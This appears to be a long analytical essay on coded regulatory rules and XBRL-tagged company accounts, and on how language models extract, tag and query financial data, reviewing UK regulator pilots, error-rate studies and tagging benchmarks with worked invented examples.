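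Shared code could weaken a safeguard in derivatives reporting. In the UK and the EU, both sides of a trade generally have to report it, and the two reports should agree. If the regulator wanted the original amount of the swap and only one bank understood this, one report would give $100 million and the other $80 million, and someone would probably investigate. If both banks used the shared code, both would report $80 million, and comparing the reports would not reveal the error.

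Banks now interpret the rules less independently than the comparison implies. Many smaller firms buy outside advice on what the rules mean, so they may already share their advisers' mistakes, much as many US companies shared one service provider's cash flow errors. Openly shared code at least lets outsiders inspect the interpretation, which they often can't do with a vendor's private software. A second team could also code each rule from the text without seeing the first version, and the two teams could compare results on test trades.

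### Whose reading counts

A bank that follows the shared code may still have broken the rule if the regulator disagrees with the code. The FCA pilot did not settle what legal status coded rules would have or who would be liable for a mistake in converting rules to code. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* lists a joint legal review among the next steps.

ISDA's members can agree among themselves that "notional amount" means the current amount, but their agreement doesn't bind a regulator. If the regulator publishes the code, firms can be more confident in the interpretation. The rule's text and the code might still give different answers in a case that nobody tested, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which one prevails.

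The second-phase team suggested writing a rule's code and text at the same time. Once a regulator has published a rule, amending it can be slow and difficult. Before publication, a programmer who asks whether a renewal is a sale can get an answer from the rule's author, who can add it to the text. Every firm would benefit, including firms that never run the code. The best argument for coding rules seems to be that it exposes ambiguities while the author can still resolve them, instead of years later in a dispute over a report.

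Code suits detailed rules much better than rules that are vague on purpose. The pilot team warned that parts of regulation depend on the firm or the situation, so a single interpretation may not be right for everyone. For example, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A programmer could turn "good outcomes" into tests, such as a maximum fee and a maximum waiting time, but a firm could then pass every test while treating customers badly in some new way. According to the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a June 2026 speech by its chief executive, some areas will still need detailed rules, but traditional rule-making will no longer work in others.

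### Definitions before code

After the pilots, the regulators turned to the vocabulary that coded rules would need. PA Consulting, which reviewed the project for them, advised against committing to a tool for writing executable rules while the technology was still developing. According to the FCA's summary, the review recommended first building a data dictionary that precisely defined the rulebook's terms. The dictionary would improve reporting even if nobody ever automated it. PA Consulting also recommended that firms keep producing their own reports using open standards, which would preserve some variety in their software.

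In the first half of 2020, the FCA and the Bank of England worked separately on improving data collection but continued to share information. The FCA's next phase focused on standardizing data and getting firms to interpret definitions the same way. In a later joint programme, the regulators also looked at what they could stop collecting. According to the Bank, the FCA planned to pilot a way of retiring data collections no longer required, which would leave firms with fewer instructions to interpret.

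In August 2026 the FCA made its Handbook of rules and guidance available through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs request the text directly. In *Making compliance simpler*, Smith lists possible uses, including tracking changes to the rules, linking rules to a firm's products and supplying AI tools with current text.

Machine-readable rules are different from the executable rules in the pilots. The API can give an agent the current wording of the mortgage rule, so the agent doesn't have to rely on an old copy or a language model's training, but it still has to work out what counts as a sale. It also can't use the API to check an old report against the rules of that time. According to the FCA's *Launch of Handbook API*, the service has no past versions and returns an error if a request specifies a past date. The error is useful because an agent that received today's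 rule instead might not notice.

The FCA now expects AI agents to do more of the work for both firms and the regulator. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). XBRL International (2026) reports that she described how the FCA intends to supervise a financial system in which agents increasingly act for customers, and its headline mentions machine-readable rules and data collection through APIs. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA also plans to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to analyze firms' activities and intervene sooner when it finds possible problems. If the regulator's agents and the firms' agents misread a rule in the same way, their agreement will make a wrong report look correct.

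Misreadings could also have more direct effects. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and that the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. An agent that misreads a lending limit might approve loans that exceed it long before the quarterly report shows a problem.

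Reporting rules are more like the instructions people give agents than tags are, but thousands of firms may follow the same rule every quarter, which can justify months of work on its meaning. A manager's request for a debt figure may come up only once, and asking the manager a question takes much less work than writing code. The pilots' approach makes more sense for instructions an agent will carry out repeatedly, such as checking each month whether a company has stayed within the debt limit in its loan agreement. Before the first check, someone can ask the lender whether leases count as debt and whether a company exactly at the limit has broken the agreement, then write the answers into both the agreement and the code.

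## Language models reading tagged accounts

An agent that checks a debt limit has to read the borrower's figures correctly, even if the lender and borrower have settled every term of the limit. It can take the figures from the human-readable document or from the XBRL tags. In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos compared these two sources using 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023.

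### The same reports in three formats

In the study that Markelevich (2025) describes, the researchers took a random sample of reports from EDGAR and asked a language model for 26 measures that appear in the main financial statements or the notes. They had not trained the model for the task, and they gave it the financial data as plain text, HTML (the web page format, which preserves tables) or XBRL. If they asked for every measure in every report, they had 130,000 answers per format, so chance would hardly affect the overall error rates.

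An invented tax note, headed "in thousands", shows what can go wrong.

| | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal tax | 4,100 | 3,600 |
| Current state tax | 700 | 600 |
| Total current tax | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Deferred tax | (300) | 200 |
| Total income tax | 4,500 | 4,400 |

The current income tax expense for 2023 is $4,800,000. A model that misses the heading will make a scale error and answer $4,800. One that takes the bottom line will answer $4,500,000, and one that reads the wrong column will answer $4,200,000. The columns may also lose their alignment in plain text. XBRL records the fact with its concept (CurrentIncomeTaxExpenseBenefit), year, unit and value (4800000). In *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, Lugo (2026) reports that Markelevich attributes the low rate of scale errors with XBRL to the rule that companies enter amounts in "raw dollars".

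The study found these error rates.

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Measures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Measures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

XBRL cut the total error rate by half compared with plain text and by 42 percent compared with HTML. The model made more mistakes with companies that were larger, had more business segments, or had more complex reporting. According to Lugo, hallucinations stayed below 2 percent when the model had the filing, and most wrong answers were real figures it had misread or confused with others.

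*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested how well models recall companies' revenue from memory and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was more than 10 percent off. For Llama-3-70B-Chat, an older open model, a tenfold increase in a company's market value raised the odds of a hallucination by about 21 percent, even though large companies' figures are widely available. An agent should therefore look up even a famous company's revenue rather than recall it.

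### What remains without the scale errors

Subtracting scale errors from the totals leaves error rates of 10.1 percent with plain text, 9.9 percent with HTML and 9.1 percent with XBRL, figures that the published summaries omit. Scale errors account for 8.05 points of the 9.05-percentage-point difference in total error rate between plain text and XBRL, and for 5.70 of the 6.56 points between HTML and XBRL. The rate of all other errors, including choosing the wrong item, was only about one point lower with XBRL.

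The subtraction works only if both sets of rates are shares of all answers. They appear to be, because Markelevich says about half of the errors were scale errors, and 8.16 is 45 percent of 18.24. If 8.16 percent were instead a share of the errors, only about a twelfth of them would be scale errors.

Some of the remaining errors may not be misreadings. Markelevich says that the team used commercial databases. If the correct answers came from those, a model that reported a figure exactly as filed would be marked wrong wherever the vendor had adjusted it, for example by taking depreciation out of cost of goods sold. Boritz and No's comparison of Compustat with XBRL filings implied a mismatch rate of 9.7 percent among facts that appeared in both. This is about as large as the remaining error, although it comes from different years and items.

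Such disagreements would affect all three formats alike and so hide part of any improvement. If they made up 6 points of the remainder in each format, the model's own errors, excluding scale errors, would have fallen from 4.1 percent with plain text to 3.1 percent with XBRL. This one-point drop would be a reduction of about a quarter instead of a tenth.

SEC staff summarized the evidence more broadly in the *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), writing that studies have found lower error rates when language models receive structured data instead of HTML or unstructured data. Their note on the Farr study mentions only scale, where the evidence is strongest. The note's other source is an article from XBRL International, which promotes the standard. The staff also wrote that people can now analyze XBRL data by asking questions in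 ordinary language. The Farr study offers less support for this use, because such questions often leave open which item the person wants.

### Why the notes improved so much

In the notes, total error fell by almost 22 points between plain text and XBRL, far more than the overall rate of scale errors. This doesn't fit the conclusion that XBRL helps with little besides scale.

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for the main statements and the notes, so the published figures show roughly how many answers came from the notes. With plain text, the share is

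(18.24 − 16.99) ÷ (29.19 − 16.99) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percent.

The same calculation gives 8 percent for HTML and 13 percent for XBRL. The notes therefore probably supplied only two or three of the 26 measures, so even a large improvement on those would barely change the total.

The summaries do not report scale errors separately for the statements and the notes. The table below shows what the other errors would be if 10 percent of answers came from the notes and the 0.11 percent scale error rate with XBRL applied equally to both.

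| Assumption | Part of the report | Other errors, plain text | Other errors, XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale errors are equally common everywhere | Main statements | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| | Notes | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Scale errors explain the whole fall in the notes | Main statements | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| | Notes | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Under the second assumption, scale errors would occur in 21.9 percent of plain-text answers from the notes but only 6.6 percent of those from the main statements. This is possible because the words "in thousands" may appear pages before the table they apply to. But a threefold difference seems large, and notes are harder to read for other reasons. The invented tax note has five similar lines, and a real report may discuss the same tax in several places.

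XBRL therefore probably reduced wrong choices in the notes but made little difference in the main statements. In the notes, the tag for current income tax expense almost repeats the words of the question. In the main statements, a line such as total assets is easy to find in any format, and for other lines XBRL can add a choice between similar concepts, such as LongTermDebt and LongTermDebtNoncurrent. This would also explain why, with XBRL, the model made fewer errors in the notes than in the main statements. However, there were so few measures from the notes that one or two unusually clear tags could have produced the whole effect.

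### Errors that a manager would notice

Scale errors are often easy to spot. A manager who knows that a company pays millions in tax will doubt an answer of $4,800, but $4,500,000 looks perfectly reasonable. If the manager would notice 90 percent of scale errors and 20 percent of the others, the unnoticed errors would be:

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale errors | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
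| Other errors | 8.1% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Total unnoticed | 8.9% | 8.5% | 7.3% |

With these invented detection rates, XBRL reduces unnoticed errors by 18 percent compared with plain text, much less than the 50 percent reduction in all errors. A program could also catch many scale errors without tags by rejecting any figure a thousand times smaller than last year's.

XBRL is more useful when an agent acts on a figure before anyone sees it. If the agent compares a borrower's debt with a limit of $900 million and reads $950 million as $950,000, it will conclude that the borrower is far below the limit. A manager might have noticed the error in the figure, but sees only that the borrower was marked "compliant".

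### Newer models and smaller tests

Markelevich told Lugo in March 2026 that the team had repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Models have advanced quickly since the original test, so the study's error rates are probably a poor guide to the best current models, but the rerun suggests that newer versions don't always read accounts better.

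The grocery test that XBRL US ran in November 2026 covered only four companies. Claude found the same figures in both sources but used 77 percent more tokens with documents. XBRL US also has an interest in the result. It promotes the XBRL standard and, according to its vice president of operations (Tauriello, 2026), has built a connector that gives Claude access to its database of filings. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside data.

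Some of the extra tokens may come from failed attempts to read the annual reports, which the software cut off after 100,000 characters. A tool that found the right pages immediately might have narrowed the gap.

Scale errors were also harmless to the final answer in the grocery task, because it asked for operating and gross margins, which are ratios. If a grocer reports operating income of 3,000 and revenue of 150,000, both in millions, the operating margin is 2 percent whether or not Claude reads the unit in the heading correctly. XBRL's main advantage in the Farr study could therefore hardly affect the margins.

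In another trial, XBRL US asked Claude about Johnson & Johnson's 2024 revenue. Without XBRL data, Claude gave the correct figures for both main divisions, $56.964 billion and $31.857 billion, but for a few smaller units it gave only fourth-quarter revenue. Its sources included Wikipedia and Motley Fool as well as the company's results. With XBRL data, its answer was more detailed. The trial suggests that tags can make an answer more complete and easier to trace, but the main figures were correct with or without them.

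Tesseract's *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* (2026), a consultancy's pilot with three UK companies and one open model, found the opposite result for token use. XBRL used 2.9 times as many tokens as the documents because the pilot supplied all the tagged facts in a report instead of selecting the relevant ones. To test how well the model extracted figures, the pilot asked it 15 questions three times each in every format. The model got 40 of 45 answers right with XBRL, 39 with PDF text and 36 with HTML text.

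One of the three companies had negative total equity. Although XBRL gives the sign explicitly, the model reported the figure correctly in only one of three attempts with XBRL, and in none with HTML or PDF. On questions about the narrative parts of the reports, the model declined to answer in 7 of 9 attempts when it had only the tagged facts, but it always answered when it had the documents. For an agent that can ask for more information, declining is often the better outcome.

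An agent can also use both sources. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that takes reported numbers from XBRL and uses text search for questions about what a filing says. Every section heading in an annual report also appears in the table of contents, and the first version of the software retrieved only 40 characters of Nvidia's risk factors. The corrected version retrieved 114,916. A financial taxonomy would not prevent a misreading caused by missing text like this.

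### Eighty concepts for revenue

Selecting a few facts saves tokens, but the person or software selecting them can choose very badly, as an experiment in *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026) shows. Fastabend heads the unit that collects XBRL reports at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and sits on XBRL International's board. For the experiment, Fastabend loaded three years of SEC data from 100 large companies into a database, together with the taxonomy, and connected a language model to it.

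Fastabend then asked five times which companies had increased revenue in 2024 while net income fell, and got five different answers. Every value in the answers was in the database, but the taxonomy had 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model did not choose consistently among them.

An invented company whose net income fell from $50 million to $45 million shows why the choice matters.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 |
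|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | 500 | 520 |
| Income from leases | 100 | 70 |
| Total revenue | 600 | 590 |

The company belongs on the list if "revenue" means sales to customers, but not if it means total revenue. A person reading the printed income statement would probably use the total because of its label and position. In a database, both figures are just tagged facts, and the model has to use the relations between concepts to identify customer sales as part of the total. In Fastabend's experiment, having the taxonomy in the database was not enough.

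Fastabend added a layer of code that picks the concept best suited to the question. Repeating a question then produced the same answer, but Fastabend, who has no background in finance, does not promise that it was correct. If the code always chose sales to customers, a manager who meant total revenue would get the same wrong list every time, without the inconsistency that had previously revealed a problem.

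This experiment is more relevant to instructions than the Farr study, although it is much smaller. A measure such as "current income tax expense" is almost the name of its tag, while a manager is likely to say "revenue" and leave the agent to work out which figure is meant. Tauriello says that XBRL US's connector prompts users who mention Ford to choose between Ford Motor Company and Ford Motor Credit Company. An agent could similarly ask which revenue figure the manager means when the most likely tags would give different answers.

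Better training may also help. Slides from CRAFT (2026), a university research consortium on financial technology, report that general-purpose models misinterpret XBRL tags and give an example in which extra training corrects a wrong choice. The tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Training can teach a model which concept accountants usually mean by a word, but not what a particular manager wants.

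Larger tests could measure this problem directly if they counted wrong choices separately. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about SEC filings, has separate error classes for the wrong unit or scale, the wrong period and the wrong measure. In the slides for *XBRL in the Age of AI* (2025), Vakilzadeh planned to give one model XBRL data, standardized data like Compustat's, or raw filings, and to record how often it confused related concepts. Vakilzadeh predicts that XBRL will do best, but the slides contain no results. Vakilzadeh later helped XBRL US build its connector, so ideally someone without a stake in the connector should repeat the comparison.

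### When the tags are also the answer key

Checking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers are tempted to treat the tagged values as the correct answers. If they also give the model those values, it can score perfectly by copying them, and any errors the company made in them will be marked correct.

The company that printed a public float of $78 million and tagged it as $78 shows what happens.

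| | Model reading the document | Model reading the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | $78 million | $78 |
| Scored against the tags | Wrong | Right |
| Scored against the printed report | Right | Wrong |

If 1 percent of tagged facts are wrong, roughly the rate XBRL US found in early filings, a model that reads the documents perfectly will score 99 percent against the tags, while a model that copies the tags perfectly will score 100 percent. The scores are reversed if the answer key is a set of correctly printed reports. Using the tags as the key instead can therefore shift the comparison by two percentage points in favor of XBRL. The Farr study found a difference half that size between plain text and XBRL in errors other than scale, although it may have used the commercial databases as its key.

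The Tesseract pilot started from the tagged facts and then checked the answers manually, which was practical because the pilot was small. This checking should remove most of the problem if the checkers went back to the printed accounts.

*VeriFin* (2026) presents a system for verifying financial claims and tests it partly on questions built from the calculation relations in XBRL filings. The test removes the fact that a question asks for but leaves the related evidence, so the model has to calculate the answer instead of copying it. For example, it might have to calculate gross profit from revenue of $500 million and cost of sales of $300 million. The test is still partly circular because the expected answer comes from the same filing as the evidence. If the company left $20 million of costs out of cost of sales and used that figure to calculate gross profit, the model would reach the expected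 $200 million and the test would not detect the error.

*VeriFin* also uses an existing set of questions about financial documents, keeping only those it could match to filings with XBRL evidence. This is reasonable for testing a system that depends on such evidence, but the results can't show what the system would do with a figure that the company never tagged.

Outside a test, an agent has no correct answers to check against, and it passes the company's tagging errors on to the manager. Validation rules catch some of these errors first. XBRL US's connector can also return data quality warnings with the facts, so the agent could tell the manager that a figure is doubtful.

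Tauriello asked Claude to collect one medical company's tax data once from the SEC's website and once through the connector. The results were nearly identical. The differences came from a restatement, a data quality issue, rounding and the way Claude extracted the data. An agent that used only one route would have missed them.

Comparing the tags with the printed page would catch other mistakes. US companies now file their accounts in Inline XBRL, which combines the readable document and the tags in one file. An agent could read both the printed figure and the tagged value, and stop if they disagree. This would expose the $78 public float and many of the model's own scale errors. It would not catch petroleum tagged as finished goods, because the figures match and only the concept is wrong.

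## Language models choosing the tags

Tagging petroleum as finished goods means choosing the wrong concept, and language models can now attempt that choice. The model is given a figure and the text or table around it, and must pick one of more than 17,000 concepts. Of the tasks researchers have measured, this is the closest to an agent matching a manager's request to a formal term.

### Four steps from a figure to a concept

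Suppose an annual report contains this invented sentence: "Interest expense was $42 million in 2025, including $38 million on our senior notes." The US GAAP taxonomy has a concept named InterestExpense and another named InterestExpenseDebt, a pair that *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives as an example of highly similar names. Going by the names, the $42 million belongs under InterestExpense and the $38 million under InterestExpenseDebt. A typical system works roughly like this:

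1. Find the figure. The software picks out 42 and 38 as amounts of money and ignores 2025, which is a year. If it misses the 38, no later step can recover it.
2. Describe the figure. The model writes what the 38 measures, such as "interest cost for the year on senior notes". If it writes only "interest expense for the year", it loses the detail that separates the two concepts.
3. Retrieve candidates. A program compares the description with every official name and definition and keeps the closest, perhaps 10 or 200. The right concept may not be among them.
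4. Re-rank the candidates. The model reads the short list and picks the best match. It may still choose InterestExpense, which also seems to fit.

Many systems do the third step with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program measures how close two embeddings a and b are by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Two concepts with nearly the same definition have nearly the same embedding, so they might score 0.91 and 0.90 against the description. Retrieval can put both on the short list, but such a small difference is a poor reason to prefer one.

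Errors also compound over the steps, as they do over a chain of mappings. If each of four independent steps is correct 90 percent of the time, the final tag is right only about 66 percent of the time.

### Finding figures and linking them to concepts

Wang and colleagues designed FinTagging to test these abilities separately. In the finding task, a model reads a sentence or table and lists the figures with their data types, such as money or percentages. In the linking task, it gets a figure with its type and context, along with the 200 closest of the 17,688 concepts, as ranked by a search. The researchers tested 13 language models without training them for either task. Five of the results are below.

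| Model | Listed figures that were correct | Figures found | Linked to the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 84% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 50% | 18.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 47% | 32% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 18% | 12.8% |
| Fino1-8B, trained for finance | 34% | 13% | 8.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 found most of the figures but linked fewer than one in five to the right concept. When it did both tasks in sequence, its accuracy was 10.7 percent.

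The search explains part of this. The right concept was among the 200 candidates for only about 33 percent of figures, and for less than 30 percent of figures in tables. DeepSeek-V3 therefore chose correctly in about 57 percent of the cases where the right concept was listed (18.9 ÷ 33). But when the researchers made sure that the right concept was always on the list, the model's overall accuracy rose only from 18.9 to 21.4 percent. If it did as well as before on the figures that the search already covered, it got only about 4 percent of the others right, so the figures that the search misses seem to be hard for the model too.

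The researchers also had three models do everything in one step, choosing from the whole taxonomy without a search, and all three scored zero. This may be weak evidence of how a model would perform if it could read the whole list. Concept names in the benchmark's answers average about 13 tokens, so all 17,688 names would take roughly 227,000 tokens, but the researchers limited inputs to 24,576. The models probably had to recall exact names from their training. Some newer models accept much longer inputs, so researchers could now repeat the test with the full list included.

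SECBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on tags from ten other annual reports, outscored all 13 language models on a measure dominated by common concepts, with 17.8 against 11.6 for DeepSeek-V3. On a measure that gives every concept equal weight, SECBERT scored 2.0 against 6.6 for DeepSeek-V3. It had apparently learned which tags companies use most, which doesn't help when a figure needs a rare tag.

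### Where the right concept gets lost

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, searched a list of 17,388 concepts for the right match to each of 2,509 figures from FinTagging. They ran the search once with the figure and its context, and once with the right concept's own name and definition.

| What the search used | Right concept ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 200 |
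|---|---|---|---|
| The figure and its surroundings | 4.1% | 24.0% | 75.2% |
| The right concept's name and definition | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |

The search works very well for someone who already knows what the figure is, but describing the figure is difficult. Tables in this test contained about 21 tagged figures on average, so the same headings and notes surround many different concepts.

This search put the right concept in its top 200 results 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the original FinTagging test. Yet Qwen3-32B, which both teams tested, then chose the right concept for 13.2 percent of figures, compared with 12.8 percent in the original test. The samples and prompts differed, but the better search seems to have helped very little.

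To improve the description, Ma and colleagues had the model fill in six fields, including the broad family (such as assets), the underlying transaction, any modifier (such as "net") and the period. The model leaves a field blank if the evidence is inconclusive. For the invented $38 million, it could enter "senior notes" as the transaction and leave the modifier blank. The system produces two such readings, searches with both and checks the leading candidates field by field. This raised final accuracy to 25.5 percent.

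In the checking step, when the right concept was among the candidates, the model favored it over the alternatives 85 percent of the time. But its scores hardly predicted whether its own reading of the figure was wrong, with a result of 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that used such scores to decide when to ask the manager would ask at almost random moments. A stronger model than Qwen3-32B may judge its own readings better.

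The problem also occurs outside accounting. The researchers repeated the experiment with 71,344 medical diagnosis codes. The right code was in the top ten results in 17 percent of cases when the search used the raw text, and in all cases when it used the code's own description. The best final accuracy was 33 percent.

### Higher scores on shorter lists

Accuracy was much higher in other tests. In *XBRLTagRec*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write a description of each figure in the style of an official definition. An embedding search then finds the ten closest concepts, and ChatGPT-3.5 ranks them in two groups of five. The system repeats the ranking with different groupings and chooses the concept that comes first most often.

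The system chose the right concept for 86.2 percent of figures, compared with 83.5 percent for the best earlier method. Repeating the ranking more than about eight times helped little. Using a stronger re-ranker helped more, and with a GPT-4 model the system reached 87.3 percent in only two rounds. No re-ranker could choose the right concept if it was not among the ten candidates.

The gap between 86 percent and FinTagging's 19 percent comes largely from differences between the tests. Hu and colleagues used part of FNXL, a dataset that covers 2,794 concepts and contains sentences but no tables, and trained their system on examples from it. When every concept counts equally, the system's score (an average of precision and recall) falls to 50.5 percent, so it still does badly on rare concepts.

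More recent models do very well when someone else has narrowed the list of tags. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on the 2025 annual reports of 90 European companies, in English, French and Greek. A model sees figures from three companies and picks the IFRS concept that the figures share. The results below are for eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column is for a simple program that picks the concept name with the most words in common with the companies' table rows.

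| Options | Eight models | Word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 97.3–99.4% | 70.2% |
| Four, more similar | 94.4–98.7% | 49.1% |
| Twenty, more similar | 89.4–97.5% | 36.3% |

With twenty options, Gemini's and Luna's error rates were each about four times as high as in the easiest test. A list of 17,000 would presumably produce many more errors. The three companies' figures also give the model more clues than a single figure would.

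The concept names on the list also account for some of the models' accuracy. In another task, the models saw four excerpts without any concept names and had to identify the one that reported a different concept. Gemini was right 95.1 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had scored 98.3 percent with four named options, scored 35.6 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

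The models also had some of the same trouble with debits and credits as human filers. They almost always recognized whether a figure was an amount of money and whether it applied to a date or a period, but they correctly identified the concept's normal debit or credit side for only 81 to 96 percent of the figures they found.

These models are newer than those in FinTagging, but most are small or inexpensive, and the four accessed through their developers' APIs ran with reasoning switched off. None of the tests on the full US GAAP list includes the most capable models of late 2026, so the 25.5 percent is probably well below what is now possible. A better model could improve both the description and the final choice, and the description has more room for improvement. If the search put the right concept on the list only 40 percent of the time, as the six-field system did with its top ten, and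 a model then chose as accurately as Gemini did from twenty options (97.5 percent), overall accuracy would be 0.40 × 0.975, or 39 percent.

### Permitted terms and right terms

Access to the official definitions doesn't ensure that a model chooses the correct tag. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, every candidate came from the official taxonomy, along with its definition if it had one. About three-quarters of the final answers were permitted terms that did not match the company's tag. XBRL US argues that AI can make structured data easier to produce, as long as a semantic layer defines what the data mean. This seems reasonable for routine filings, because a company usually has last year's tags to start from. None of these tests gave the models those tags.

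Software can guarantee that a model writes only permitted terms. As the model produces a name piece by piece, the software blocks any piece that cannot lead to a term on the permitted list. After "InterestExpense", for example, it allows "Debt" but blocks "SeniorNotes" if the list has no such concept. The software checks only spelling, so it accepts both InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt, even when only one is the correct tag.

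Filtering by data type gets a little closer to the meaning. In the same experiment, the search considered only concepts of the figure's type, so it never compared an amount of money with a number of shares. The filter never removed the right concept, but it left an average of 6,919 others to choose from.

Restricting the output can make errors harder to notice. Suppose a model that can write anything gets 70 percent of tags right, picks the wrong official concept for 20 percent and invents a name for 10 percent. A program can spot every invented name by looking it up. If the software allows only official names, and half of the former inventions become right answers, accuracy rises to 75 percent. But the share of wrong answers that look valid also rises, from 20 to 25 percent. Letting the model answer "none of these" would keep some of those errors visible, provided it gives that answer when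 no official concept fits.

A fixed list of terms seems to have prevented most mismatches in wording when a language model extended an ontology. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (Mishra, Meena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model read texts and proposed statements such as "X is a kind of Y". In one task, a filter kept only statements with at least one of their two terms on a supplied list. The result matched the reference ontology almost as well when the scoring required identical words (0.848) as when it accepted similar meanings (0.869). The gap was wider in a harder task without a list (0.535 and 0.742), because the model often expressed the right idea in different words.

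Even after filtering, about 7 percent of the statements that assigned a term to a type were wrong. The researchers did not run the system without the filter, so its effect is uncertain. The filter also did not fully restrict terms to the list, since an unlisted term could pass if it was paired with a listed one.

The system also allowed only six relations, such as "is a" and "part of", so it scored zero on all others. Mishra and colleagues note that the test data may contain few of these other relations. But an agent limited to the same six could not record that a bank lends to a company, even if it interpreted the text correctly.

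### Companies' tags as the answer key

The FinTagging experiments count an answer as right only if it matches the company's own tag, but companies sometimes choose wrong concepts or disagree about which one fits. Suppose 60 percent of companies tag a certain charge with concept A and 40 percent with concept B, and both choices are defensible. A model that always picks A scores 60 percent, and one that picks A and B at random in the same proportions as the companies scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent, though neither makes an accounting mistake.

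Wang and colleagues had two analysts check the tags in 1,949 sentences and tables, with a senior expert to settle disagreements. The analysts agreed 96 percent of the time, which is good evidence that people can judge the tags consistently. However, the analysts only had to say whether the company's concept was appropriate. They did not list other appropriate concepts, so a model may have lost points for choosing one of them.

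Qian and colleagues had two accounting experts review a tenth of the test and judge each figure by the official definitions, regardless of the tag the company had chosen. The experts corrected 2.1 percent of the tags they checked in one task and considered another 1.6 percent ambiguous. They also found that 5.1 percent of the supposedly wrong options could have been right. Correcting the reviewed items changed the eight models' scores on them by at most 1.4 percentage points.

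However, the researchers had left out options that companies use interchangeably for the same line. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the cases in which accountants disagree. The scores of 97 percent and above therefore apply to figures with a fairly clear answer. A better key for the difficult cases would list every concept that experts accept and give credit for any of them.

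Companies' tags may also become less useful as an answer key if models start to choose them, because another model that makes the same mistakes will be marked correct. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026), which describes a method for following a line in a company's accounts from one filing to the next, treats a tag chosen by a model as weaker evidence than one chosen by the filer.

### From figures to instructions

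A manager who asks an agent for "interest on the notes" gives it no value, table or data type to rule out candidate tags. But the manager often comes closer to naming the concept than a table does, and the search by Ma and colleagues worked almost perfectly when it had the right name and definition.

Six concepts did not rank first in a search for their own names, including Assets, Liabilities, Revenues, Goodwill and Depreciation. Longer names containing the same word ranked above them. Managers would naturally use these short names, so a search tool could do worst on some of the simplest requests. The researchers added a correction for name length. In their development sample, among figures whose correct concept had a one-word name, the correction raised the share with that concept in the top ten from zero to 57 percent.

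In another task, Qian and colleagues gave the models a concept and had them select every matching figure in the three excerpts. Even when a model had recognized the concept correctly, it missed at least one figure in 27 to 42 percent of cases. An agent that understands "revenue" but finds only this year's figure can't calculate revenue growth.

When an agent asks the manager to choose between concepts, it can show the value of each one. In the invented report, these are $42 million for all interest and $38 million for the senior notes. The manager can then answer without knowing the name of either concept.

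## Agents that query databases through an ontology

Answering a question about a company's business usually takes more than matching one term. The agent has to find the right tables in a database, decide how to join them and which records to count, and write the query, most often in SQL, the standard database language. It works from someone else's words, as it does when following an instruction.

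An agent can work from the database's schema, which lists table names, column names and data types. Or it can work through a semantic layer, which the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formally specified mapping between users' business concepts and the database. A knowledge graph similarly presents the data as linked statements in an ontology's terms, such as "this agent sold that policy".

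### One question, two routes

Suppose a manager at an online retailer asks in early December, "How many active customers did we have last quarter?" The retailer's database has an orders table and a customers table with a "status" column.

An agent that sees only the schema might proceed like this:

1. It takes "last quarter" to mean July to September, the last full calendar quarter.
2. It guesses that "active" is a value in the status column. If it stops there, it counts the accounts that are open today, because the column keeps no history.
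3. If it notices this problem, it may look for customers who ordered something in the quarter, and join the two tables.
4. It counts the rows of the joined table, which gives the number of orders, or it counts each customer once.

With a semantic layer, the agent has fewer decisions to make:

1. It finds a measure named "active customers", which the layer defines as customers with at least one order in the period.
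2. It finds that "last quarter" means the last complete quarter of the company's financial year, August to October.
3. It submits the measure and the period, and the layer's software writes the SQL.

| What the query counts | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Accounts open today | 12,000 |
| Orders, July to September | 19,000 |
| Customers who ordered, July to September | 7,400 |
| Customers who ordered, August to October | 7,900 |

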